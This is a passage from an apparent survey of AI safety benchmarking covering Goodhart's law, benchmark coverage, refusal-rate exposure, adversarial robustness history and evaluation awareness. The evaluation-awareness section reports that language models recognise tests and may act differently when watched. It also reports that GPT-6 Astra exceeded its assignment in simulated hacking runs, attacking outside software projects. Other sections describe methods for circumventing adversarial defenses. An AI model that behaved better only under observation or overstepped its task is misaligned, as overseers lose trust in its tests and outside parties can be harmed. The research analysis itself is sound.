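Researchers who care mainly about the worst outcomes also have reason to choose tractable work. A project's effect depends on several factors multiplied together, including the importance of the problem and the chance of making progress on it. If one factor is close to zero, the others can't make up for it. Partial improvements can also be very valuable. Raising a safeguard's reliability from 99.9% to 99.99% prevents nine-tenths of the remaining failures, even without proof that the system is safe in every conceivable case.

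That arithmetic holds only if the remaining failures are accidents. A capable system trying to get past the safeguard would look for the 0.01% of cases where it fails. Defenders answer that other systems can watch for such attempts, and that safeguards only need to make an attack more trouble than it is worth. That may be enough against a moderately capable adversary, but it is less reassuring against one far more capable than everything guarding it.

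An example with invented numbers shows what each side needs to be true. A field has 100 researcher-years to divide between an easy problem with a good benchmark and a hard problem without one. Let $p$ be the percentage of a problem that a single researcher-year would solve. Extra people help less and less, so progress grows with the square root of effort. The transfer rate $t$ is the share of that progress that becomes a reduction in the original concern. If $x$ researcher-years go to the easy problem, the concern shrinks by this percentage:

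$$R = t_{\text{easy}}\,p_{\text{easy}}\sqrt{x} + t_{\text{hard}}\,p_{\text{hard}}\sqrt{100-x}$$

Suppose $p_{\text{easy}}$ is 10, so the whole field working together could finish the easy problem, and $t_{\text{hard}}$ is 80%. At present, 90% of the effort goes to the easy problem.

| Transfer from the easy problem | Share of the hard problem the whole field could solve | Reduction with 90% on the easy problem | Best possible reduction | Best share for the easy problem |
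|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 14.5% | 18.9% | 28% |
| 10% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 10.2% | 96% |
| 1% | 2.5% | 1.6% | 2.2% | 20% |

If the field could solve a fifth of the hard problem, Wentworth would be right, and the current division would waste almost a quarter of the possible benefit. If it could solve only 2.5%, the defenders would be right, and the current division would be nearly ideal. But if, in that second case, only 1% of progress on the easy problem transferred, most people should again move to the hard problem, although the field would achieve little either way.

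In general, the hard problem deserves more than half the effort when $t_{\text{hard}}\,p_{\text{hard}}$ is larger than $t_{\text{easy}}\,p_{\text{easy}}$. Much of the dispute comes from each side emphasizing a different number. Wentworth thinks transfer from the easy problems is close to zero, while the defenders think direct progress on the hard ones is close to zero. Both could be correct. The formula also leaves out what others learn from a failed attempt such as Alice's, a benefit that the people in Hoelzemann and colleagues' model neglect.

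Researchers can measure some kinds of transfer. Interpretability tools developed on the easiest models in *AuditBench* would not have helped with those trained harder not to confess. But the methods that Chen and colleagues' agents found for reducing sycophancy and similar failures also worked on unfamiliar benchmarks and larger models. Transfer therefore looks decent for failures that people can already observe and poor for concealment. Neither experiment tested transfer to systems much more capable than today's.

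### What the 2016 problems left out

Some critics think the problems researchers study because they are easy to measure are too far removed from ordinary workplaces. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe, compares real failures with three of the problems that Amodei and colleagues proposed in 2016.

For safe exploration, they chose a 2018 accident in which an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software had failed to identify a pedestrian who was crossing outside a crosswalk, and the operator was looking at a phone. US accident investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". Uber's managers already had a way to check on their operators but rarely used it. A machine learning researcher might instead treat the accident as a problem of absent supervision, or how a system should behave when its overseer isn't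 watching.

The driver in a fatal 2016 Tesla crash in Florida could have overridden the car, so in a technical sense people could interrupt it safely. Investigators found that the driver relied too much on the automation and did not understand its limits.

Raji and Dobbe's example of side effects is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations. The contest led to a lawsuit over the exposure of customers' private viewing records. The harm came from the data people needed to compete, not from anything a recommendation system did.

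Their example of scalable oversight is an IBM Watson system for recommending cancer treatments, on which a Texas hospital had spent $62 million. Privacy law kept the developers from using patient records, so they relied on medical guidelines and journal articles. The system's advice was often too general to help doctors. When a new drug changed the treatment of some lung cancers, the evidence included only four lung cancer patients, too few to alter the system's recommendations.

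A benchmark for any of these problems would probably have missed the managers who didn't check or the records that developers couldn't see. Raji and Dobbe therefore want researchers to derive safety problems from real cases, study mistakes in engineering practice, and involve the people a system affects. Raji and Dobbe picked their cases to fit the problems, so the cases can't show how often technical faults matter less than organizational ones. Machine learning researchers can also reasonably leave safety culture to others, as long as somebody with influence is working on it.

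Wentworth and these critics agree that researchers are looking in the wrong place, but would move them in nearly opposite directions. Wentworth wants more work on future systems that nobody can test yet, while Raji and Dobbe want more attention to accidents that have already happened.

### What 210 safety benchmarks test

Yu and colleagues provide the broadest count of which risks safety benchmarks test. They searched machine learning, language and fairness conferences, along with preprints, for papers that mentioned a benchmark and a term such as safety, bias or privacy. They stopped at 210 benchmarks, when adding more no longer revealed new patterns. They classified each benchmark by whether people are aware of the risk it tests and whether they understand that risk.

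| What the benchmark tests | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risks defined in advance | 170 | Known jailbreak prompts |
| Anticipated but poorly understood risks | 33 | Automated searches for new jailbreaks |
| Documented phenomena that safety tests rarely cover | 5 | Worse performance on unfamiliar data |
| Unforeseen behavior | 2 | Herding among several interacting models |

The imbalance is partly a result of how benchmarks are made. Someone normally has to define a failure before writing a benchmark for it, so we should expect few benchmarks for unforeseen behavior. Risks defined in advance can also be very important. And because the reviewers searched for benchmarks, they would have missed researchers who study poorly understood risks in other ways. The five benchmarks for documented phenomena are better evidence of streetlighting, because researchers already know how to study those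 problems and mostly haven't brought them into safety testing.

The scoring methods are more worrying. In 79% of the benchmarks, the main or only result was a pass or fail rate. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harms, and 14 of those included a principled reason for their levels. Benchmarks can grade severity, but this is harder than counting failures, even though severity is a large part of what makes a risk worth working on. Only 72 benchmarks came with an explicit account of their blind spots. Yu and colleagues describe their exact counts as indicative, but small coding errors would hardly change proportions this lopsided.

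The tests that companies commonly reported in 2025 had larger gaps. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks into the risk categories of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions concerned the tendency to state false information as fact. None concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. However, most of the six benchmarks tested general knowledge and reasoning and were not designed to cover such risks.

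Researchers have built more specialized benchmarks to test new concerns, which counts against the strongest versions of the streetlight objection. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) examines 40 benchmarks for agents, AI systems that act by using software tools. Nine mainly address the safety of several agents working together, and six address autonomy and control. The benchmarks' methods vary less than their topics. Of the 40, 34 run in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and 28 score agents by fixed rules. None tests whether an agent loses its safety instructions when it summarizes a long conversation to save space.

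### Which failures matter most?

Even among risks that benchmarks cover, refusal rates can be a poor guide to what needs work. The gap is wider once Yu and colleagues' exposure estimates for Claude 3 Haiku (failure rate times share of real requests) include violence and sexual content:

| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Requests let through per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1.1 |
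| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 6.9 |
| Violence or extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 120 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 1,150 |

These figures correct an error in the paper's main table, which swaps the refusal rates and results for violence and sexual content. The table's inputs would give products of about 0.0015 for violence and 0.009 for sexual content, but it lists 0.0115 and 0.0012. The appendix pairs the refusal rates with the right categories, and its products are correct.

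The model is about nine times as likely to let through a sexual request as a self-harm request, but it lets through an estimated total of about a thousand times as many sexual requests. Weighting by exposure can also change which problem comes first. Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model, refused 79.3% of violent requests and 80.2% of sexual ones. A team that looked only at refusal rates would start with violence, although the model would let through about seven times as many sexual requests as violent ones.

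Exposure still doesn't account for how severe each failure is. For Claude 3 Haiku, self-harm would be the higher priority if the average self-harm failure did more than a thousand times as much damage as the average failure involving sexual content. That is possible, since some sexual requests are harmless and a bad answer about self-harm could contribute to a death. The shares of real requests also come from a single collection of chats, whose users may not be typical.

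Yu and colleagues tried to include severity in a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health. They weighted scenarios using a clinical scale and combined the results with estimates of how many teenagers use each chatbot. In scenarios involving suicide attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time. The estimated potential harm was about 14 times as large for the OpenAI model, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. The calculation depends on rough assumptions about usage, and the language model that graded the answers agreed exactly with an expert on only 77% of 30 sampled judgments.

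## What happens to a measure when a whole field tries to raise it?

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. People have since applied his remark to almost any kind of target, and it now covers several different failures. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial failures. Only some of these failures make a benchmark unusable.

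### Luck and the winning score

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the measurement. Anyone who picks the method with the highest score selects partly for quality and partly for luck. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable, since no proxy is exact.

Let a method's score $M$ be its true quality $G$ plus noise $N$. Suppose that $G$ and $N$ are independent, average zero, and follow bell curves with the same variance. If a method scores 2, nothing favors quality over noise as the explanation, so on average each contributed half. The method's expected quality is therefore 1. For bell curves of any width, the rule is

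$$E[G \mid M] = \frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_N^2}\, M$$

where $\sigma_G^2$ and $\sigma_N^2$ are the variances of quality and noise. If the noise had only a hundredth of the variance of quality, a method scoring 2 would have an expected quality of 1.98.

Competition makes the overstatement larger. Machine learning contests, as Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes them, rank each team by its best model so far on one fixed set of hidden data. With equal variances, and quality measured in standard deviations, picking the top score gives these averages:

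| Submissions | Winner's score | Winner's true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

More submissions produce a better winner, so the contest is still useful. But they also make the winner's score overstate its quality by a larger margin.

The problem is worse when the submissions hardly differ, because luck then decides the winner. Suppose a company trains 100 versions of a model, each with a true failure rate of 5% on harmful prompts, and tests every version on 440 prompts, the length of *SORRY-Bench*. If the failures are random, the luckiest version will fail on only about 2.6% of the prompts. If the company published that figure, it would report about half the true failure rate without cheating.

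Fortune (2026) reported suspicions that OpenAI had raised some scores for its GPT-6 Astra model by rerunning tests under different conditions, but didn't establish that this happened. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many items its internal test for false statements contained. Without that number, readers can't work out how much luck might have contributed to the score.

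Luck of this kind is easy to remove: someone tests the winner again on fresh items.

### Extremes, shortcuts and opponents

Fresh items help less with extremal Goodhart, in which a proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range but stops tracking it at extreme values. Among ordinary chatbots, those that contradict users more often probably flatter them less, but a model trained to score ever higher on a measure of contradiction might end up contradicting people who are right. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, which reports the company's tests of the model, describes what may be a mild case. Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than its predecessor but slightly more often dismissive or discouraging, and Anthropic thinks the two changes may be linked. The effect is clearer when developers optimize against a reward model for too long.

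In causal Goodhart, someone changes the score without advancing the goal. HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, grades each answer against a list of criteria, and a longer answer has more chances to meet them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore adjusts for length, subtracting 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adding points to shorter answers at the same rate. Before the adjustment, GPT-5.5 scored higher than the newer GPT-5.6 Sol (58.4 to 55.6), but afterwards GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher (57.0 to 56.5). OpenAI could make this correction because it knew about the shortcut and could count characters, but no one can correct for a shortcut they haven't noticed.

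In adversarial Goodhart, other people or systems respond to the measure in pursuit of their own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant connect it with Campbell's law, which holds that the more people rely on a social indicator for decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. A company that trains its model on a benchmark's questions is one example, as are companies that have gamed leaderboards based on users' votes. The language model being tested could also be an adversary.

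### Benchmarks that survived heavy reuse

The standard image recognition benchmarks suggest that competition doesn't always ruin a measure. By the late 2010s, researchers had spent almost ten years tuning models against the same public test pictures in ImageNet and in CIFAR-10, a smaller collection of small images in ten classes such as frogs and trucks. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for both to check how much of the progress was real.

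The researchers followed the original procedures closely. For ImageNet, they collected pictures uploaded to the photo site Flickr in a similar period and paid online workers to pick out the ones that showed a given object. For CIFAR-10, two of the researchers did the job of the original student labelers. This produced 10,000 new pictures for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model dropped from 83% to 72%. But the ranking barely changed. That model slipped to third, the model that had been fourth came first, and AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the deep learning boom, stayed 64th.

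A drop like this can have three sources:

$$\text{drop} = \text{overfitting to the old pictures} + \text{harder new pictures} + \text{chance}$$

Chance explains little of the drop, because with 10,000 pictures it shifts a score by only about one point either way. If overfitting were the main cause, the latest models should have lost the most, since researchers had tuned them after years of feedback from the same test. Instead, they lost less than older models. Each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test.

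The remaining explanation for the lower scores is that the new pictures were harder. Recht and colleagues made two more ImageNet test sets from the same pool of correctly labeled pictures, choosing ones that more of the workers had recognized as examples of the class. Compared with the original test set, models did about 12 points worse on the main new set and 2 points better on the set of most-recognized pictures. This 14-point difference is about as large as the gap between the best and worst of the neural networks that came after AlexNet. An accuracy figure therefore depends heavily on small decisions about which pictures to keep. The experiment can't rule out that overfitting lowered every model's score on the new pictures by roughly the same amount, which would also leave the ranking unchanged.

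The result extends beyond images. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, studied more than 100 contests on the platform Kaggle, where competitors see a public ranking throughout but organizers decide the winner on data used only once. They found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

Recht and colleagues suggest two reasons why reuse did so little harm. The test may have influenced researchers only in limited ways, so that little information about its particular pictures leaked into their models. Or the models may have been too similar to exploit the test's quirks in different ways. The experiments couldn't distinguish between these explanations. Another possible reason follows from the regression formula. The ImageNet models ranged from 21% to 83% accuracy, so a point of noise was small by comparison.

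In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt also cites a harder test as evidence for trusting rankings over scores. Researchers built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web data that matched ImageNet in size but was otherwise as different as they could make it. They then trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet.

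### What safety tests lack

ImageNet's task stayed fixed, so a photograph of a spaniel had the same correct label in 2012 and 2019. A safety test often stands in for an attacker who learns and adapts, and published defenses against adversarial images repeatedly scored well until someone designed an attack for them. Even the ranking of models on a safety test can mislead. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on a fixed set of jailbreaks written to defeat its earlier models, and it says their lower refusal rates were to be expected. Some of the new model's lead therefore comes from how OpenAI built the set. OpenAI's other test, in which attackers adjust their strategy as they go, gives a fairer comparison.

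Labels are also less objective in safety. Recht and colleagues could remove mislabeled pictures by looking at them. Whether an answer about drug doses is harmful depends on who is asking and what they do next, so two careful graders may disagree with no way to settle it. Developers increasingly leave the grading to language models, which, Hardt warns, are biased in their own favor. Statistical methods can correct some of this bias using a few human labels. But once the model being tested is as good as its judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would.

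Hardt also urges caution about language models because nobody outside the company knows what data a model was trained on. A weaker model may score well only because it was trained for the test. Hardt proposes training every model on the same task data before testing, so that all are equally prepared. That makes sense for a skill such as arithmetic, but it would defeat the purpose of a safety test, because training every model to refuse harmful requests would change the behavior the test is supposed to detect.

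There may also be no single ranking to preserve. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of why the order held, in which each network $j$ has one level of skill $s_j$, each picture has a difficulty $\tau$, and

$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi(s_j - \tau)$$

where $\Phi$ is a curve rising from 0 to 1. Harder pictures then lower everyone's score and leave the order alone. They don't claim that this is the true explanation. But HarmBench, the refusal test that Stewart and colleagues analyzed, fits such a picture poorly, since one number per model predicted its results less well than three. If models have separate tendencies for direct requests and for copyrighted text, changing the mix of prompts can change which model comes first. In benchmarks that combine many tasks, Hardt notes, merely adding a few weak models to the table can reorder the leaders.

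### Models that recognize tests

Unlike an image classifier, which treats a test photograph like any other, a language model may pick up signs that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. A model that behaved better because it recognized a test would be an example of Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial mechanism, which requires only a system that responds to the measure and has different aims from the tester's.

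In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) directly measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of model activity, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. Their measure is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and among the closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest scored highest. The answers also depended on which model had produced the real-use records, enough to reorder the ranking, so the researchers had to correct for this.

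A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about being tested unprompted. To measure how often models do, companies search the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, and their 2026 system cards mostly report more of this awareness than in earlier models. In simulated coding work, OpenAI found signs of it in 9.6% of GPT-6 Astra's runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found them in 41.1% of Astra's runs on its own tests, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. OpenAI's November card, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports still more signs in the next version. Anthropic describes Sonnet 5's stated awareness as significantly higher than that of earlier models.

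These percentages count only what a model writes down. Stated awareness fell to 16% of samples for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. According to Forkast, Apollo cautioned that the newer model might be less aware or might only show it less. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that the internal activity of six open models distinguished test prompts from ordinary conversation, yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to an honesty test contained no sign of awareness. Test questions differ from everyday chat in many ways, so the internal difference doesn't prove that a model has concluded it is being tested, but it does mean that a model's silence is only weak evidence that it hasn't.

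The evidence on whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behavior is mixed. Anthropic reports only modest effects so far. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which a reasoning model's statement that it was being tested had little effect on what it did. When OpenAI excluded every coding task where either model had shown awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehavior than its predecessor, compared with 53% fewer overall, so stated awareness doesn't explain the improvement. But Li and colleagues point to several experiments in which researchers altered the internal activity associated with awareness and the models' safety-related behavior changed. A large effect in today's models seems unlikely on this evidence, but few of the studies could detect awareness that a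 model didn't state.

A worst case with invented numbers shows how much could depend on this. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognizes a test, and behaves in the remaining tests as it does in real use. If it recognizes a share $a$ of the tests, then

$$\text{failure rate in use} = \frac{\text{failure rate on the test}}{1 - a}$$

If models never fail on test items they recognize, a model that fails 1% of the time on the test and recognizes 90% of the items would fail 10% of the time in use. A model that fails 2% of the time and recognizes only 20% would fail 2.5% of the time in use. The first model is more dangerous, but the test would rank it as safer. Harder pictures lowered every image classifier's score but barely changed their ranking. Recognition, however, helps some models more than others, and it seems to help the newest most, so Hardt's defense of rankings gives little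 reason to trust them here.

The error can also go the other way, because a model that thinks a situation is simulated may do things it would avoid if the consequences were real. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, put Astra through simulated hacking exercises without telling it whether the internet was off limits. In 60 of 499 runs, the model went beyond its assignment, in some cases attacking outside software projects. Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, and the institute could not tell how much this affected the model's behavior.

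Some evaluators have responded by declining to interpret their results. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, given the model's awareness of being tested and the short time available for testing. In an earlier case, an outside evaluator issued no alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often stated that it was being tested (Heidari et al.). In 2025 Anthropic withheld the full results of a set of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model so often recognized them (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI's card suggests treating tests in which a model reasons about its grading much like tests whose questions leaked into its training data.

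The main remedy is to make tests more like real use. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation up to the last step, and had the new model continue from there. When another model had to pick the genuine continuation out of a pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Anthropic also found that Sonnet 5 generally had more trouble telling a scenario from real use when it was based on a real session than when it was wholly invented. But this approach needs a real transcript to start from, and Anthropic notes that some high-stakes situations may not have one. Those situations include many of the cases that people worry about most.

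## What did benchmarks do for research on adversarial robustness?

Adversarial robustness is the earliest of the three waves, so researchers have had the most time to re-test each other's results. It began as a finding about what neural networks learn. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took pictures that an image classifier labeled correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make it give a wrong answer of their choice. If $x$ is the picture, $r$ the change and $l$ the wrong label, they tried to solve

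$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x+r) = l$$

where $f$ is the classifier and $\|r\|_2$ is the overall size of the change. For every picture they tried, they found a change that people could hardly see. In one set of examples, the network AlexNet labeled every altered picture an ostrich.

Random noise does much less damage than changes designed to fool a network. In tests on handwritten digits, a network still got about half the pictures right when they had so much noise that people could hardly read them. It got every digit wrong when the changes were designed to fool it, even though they were about one-sixteenth as strong as the noise. Some of these changes also fooled networks with a different design or different training pictures, so the weakness wasn't specific to one network.

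### A toy problem with clear rules

Ian Goodfellow, one of the discoverers, and two colleagues soon proposed a way to score classifiers on this weakness. A small enough change shouldn't affect what a picture shows, so the altered picture can keep its old label. According to *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), by Gilmer, Adams and colleagues including Goodfellow, the proposal was meant as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate. Its inventors hoped that a solution would carry over to other problems.

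The resulting score is called robust accuracy. It is the share of test pictures that a classifier labels correctly whatever the attacker does within a fixed limit:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \Pr_{(x,y)}\big[\, f(x+\delta) = y \ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \,\big]$$

Here $y$ is the right label, $\delta$ is the attacker's change to the picture, and $\varepsilon$ is the most that any single number in the picture may change. A digital picture stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as numbers from 0 to 255. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, so the attacker may raise or lower every number by up to 8, about 3% of the range. This allows a faint pattern across the whole picture but not adding a single white dot to a black background.

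Unlike a refusal score, robust accuracy needs no judgment about harm, because it depends only on whether a classifier still gives the right label after a picture is changed. But nobody can try every possible change, and Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench* that computing the exact score is intractable even for single-layer networks. Researchers therefore run an attack, a program that searches for a change that makes the network mislabel the picture. If the attack finds one, the network has failed on that picture, but if it finds none, either the network is robust or the attack is weak. Robust accuracy measured this way is therefore only an upper limit, and researchers who put little effort into attacking their own network will get a better score.

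Other methods can prove that no change within the limit would fool a network. They give a lower bound on its robustness, but this bound is often far below the true value.

### Training against the worst case

The most durable defense treats training as a contest between an attacker and a defender. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed it as a single formula:

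$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The loss $L$ measures how badly the network does, and $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable weights. In the inner part of the formula, the attacker finds the allowed change that makes the loss as high as possible. In the outer part, the defender chooses weights that keep the average loss low despite these changes.

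To solve the inner problem, the researchers start from a random change within the limit. They calculate the gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each number in the picture would increase the loss, and move every number a small step in the direction that increases it. They pull back any number that goes past the limit, then repeat. For CIFAR-10, they take seven steps of 2 levels each, with a limit of 8. To solve the outer problem, they use adversarial training, which means training the network as usual but on the altered pictures with their original labels.

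The method works only if the inner search finds changes that are close to the worst possible. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures, and it reached almost the same loss every time. That doesn't rule out a rare, much worse change, but it suggests that other gradient-based attacks would be unlikely to find one. The number of steps also matters. Networks trained against a one-step attack withstood that attack but, when larger changes were allowed, had no resistance to the longer search.

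On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network got 87.3% of ordinary pictures right and 45.8% under the strongest attack. With normal training, the same kind of network got 95.2% of ordinary pictures right. Accuracy under attack was much higher on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, at 89.3%. Mądry and colleagues thought these results showed that "secure neural networks are within reach", and they published their code and invited others to break the networks.

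### Defenses that failed a better test

Other groups soon reported defenses that seemed to do better. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses from papers accepted that year at ICLR, a leading conference. Each was claimed to withstand an attacker who knew everything about the network, and none came with a mathematical proof.

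Seven of the nine defenses mostly worked by disrupting the gradient. Some processed the image in a way that has no usable gradient, some added randomness, and some used such a long chain of calculations that the gradient exploded or vanished. An attack that follows the gradient then fails to find the harmful changes, even though they still exist.

Athalye and colleagues found a way around each of these obstacles. Suppose a defense cleans up a picture before classifying it, using a step that has no gradient. Since the cleaned picture looks much like the original, the attacker can run the real defense forwards but calculate the gradient as if the cleaning step did nothing. If the defense is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. If the calculation is too long, the attacker rewrites the problem so that the gradient doesn't have to pass through it.

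With these techniques, the researchers completely circumvented six of the seven defenses and partly circumvented the seventh. They kept to the limits each paper had set for the attacker. Four of the defenses, used on their own, fell to 0% accuracy, and two others fell to 5% and 9%. The two defenses that hadn't spoiled the gradient were forms of adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' network scored 47%, about what they had reported.

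The paper also lists warning signs. For example, something is wrong with an attack if an attacker who can see inside a network does worse than one who can't, or if an attacker who may change a picture without limit ever fails.

Researchers responded by testing more carefully. In 2017 almost nobody tried an adaptive attack, one designed for the particular defense, but by 2020 nearly every defense paper included one. To check whether this had solved the problem, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked thirteen defenses from ICLR and two other leading conferences, and broke all of them (*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, 2020). Most of the defenses added no robustness, since the attacks reduced their accuracy to that of a baseline model.

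The team chose the thirteen defenses to illustrate different ideas, not at random, so the result doesn't mean that every defense of the period was worthless. But the team didn't choose them for being easy to break, and all had passed peer review. The researchers who proposed the defenses agreed that the attacks worked, apart from one group that didn't reply.

Tramèr and colleagues did this with existing techniques. Teams testing their own defenses had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one. In one defense, each layer of the network passed on only its strongest signals and set the others to zero. A tiny change to the picture could then cause large jumps inside the network, which made the gradient useless. In such cases, an attack that needs no gradient sometimes works better. Tramèr and colleagues also found that several teams had combined adversarial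 training with an idea of their own and made the network less robust than adversarial training alone would have.

This was partly a case of Goodhart's law, but the definition of robust accuracy remained sound. A network that kept the right label under every allowed change to its input would have been just as valuable in 2020 as in 2014. The estimates of robust accuracy failed because each team had to attack its own defense and had little reason to try as hard as an enemy would.

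### A shared attack and a leaderboard

The obvious remedy was to have someone else run the attack. Croce and Hein's *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) supplied a standard one, AutoAttack, which combines four attacks. Two are versions of the step-by-step search that Mądry and colleagues used, one looks for the smallest change that fools the network, and one uses no gradient. A network gets credit for a picture only if it withstands all four. The settings are the same for every network, so nobody can weaken the test by accident or choose a number of steps that favors their own network.

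The same year, Croce and colleagues launched RobustBench, a public leaderboard whose organizers run AutoAttack on each submitted network themselves. By then there were more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples, and it was often unclear which defenses had really improved anything.

Tramèr and colleagues had concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each defense needs its own. Croce and colleagues dealt with this by restricting what people could submit to their benchmark. They don't accept networks whose gradients are zero, networks that behave randomly, or networks that solve an optimization problem each time they classify a picture. They also flag results that look unreliable, invite outsiders to try stronger attacks, and list the lowest accuracy that any attack has reduced each network to.

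These restrictions are a mild form of streetlighting. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that randomness can improve robustness, but the leaderboard excludes randomized defenses because nobody knows how to test them reliably in a standard way. This was probably the right choice after the failures of 2018 and 2020, since a leaderboard open to every defense would have filled with ones that only looked strong.

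### What robustness costs

Once measurements were dependable, robust accuracy rose steadily. The best result on CIFAR-10 was 66.56% in 2021, compared with about 46% for Mądry and colleagues' network, measured under an older attack. It has since reached 75.28%, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compared all 186 adversarially trained networks on RobustBench with ordinary ones.

Papers on robustness usually compare a new network with earlier robust networks and leave out how well an ordinary one would do. Bunzel's comparison supplies this missing figure for the four versions of the test:

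| Pictures | Limit on the attacker | Networks | Most robust network, under attack | Same network, no attack | Best ordinary network, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per color value | 98 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 in overall size | 20 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 per color value | 38 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per color value | 30 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

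In the first row, the price of robustness is 5.9 percentage points of ordinary accuracy. That sounds small, but it means that the robust network makes about 13 times as many mistakes on pictures nobody has tampered with. Some of the gap exists because the best ordinary networks use other designs. Across all 98 networks in that row, the average gap is 12.0 points when Bunzel compares them with the best ordinary network, and 7.6 points when the comparison is with a network of the same or a similar design. (For about half of all the networks, Bunzel had to use a similar design, because nobody had published an ordinary accuracy for the exact one.)

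Whether the price is worth paying depends on how often attackers show up. Goodfellow suggested weighing a network's two accuracies accordingly. Suppose that a share $q$ of the pictures come from an attacker who keeps to the 8/255 limit, and that an ordinary network gets all of those wrong, which is close to what happens when an attacker can see inside it. The ordinary and the robust network then do equally well when

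$$99.5\,(1-q) = 93.6\,(1-q) + 75.28\,q$$

which gives a $q$ of about 7.3%. If attackers supply fewer pictures than that, the robust network makes more mistakes overall. This treats all mistakes as equally bad. If a mistake caused by an attacker did ten times as much damage as an ordinary one, the robust network would be the better choice once attackers supplied 0.8% of the pictures. For most uses of image recognition even that seems high, but for a system that people have a strong motive to fool it could be low.

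### Would anyone attack this way?

Gilmer and colleagues raised a more basic objection in 2018. Well over fifty recent papers had used roughly the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random picture and may change it only slightly, and many of them described this as a security problem. But Gilmer's team couldn't find a convincing example of a real product or service where an attacker would have to make a change nobody could detect.

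The most common example was a stop sign altered so subtly that a self-driving car would misread it. Someone who wanted to cause a crash could instead cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, which requires no knowledge of machine learning. Wind sometimes knocks signs down too, so cars have to cope with missing signs anyway.

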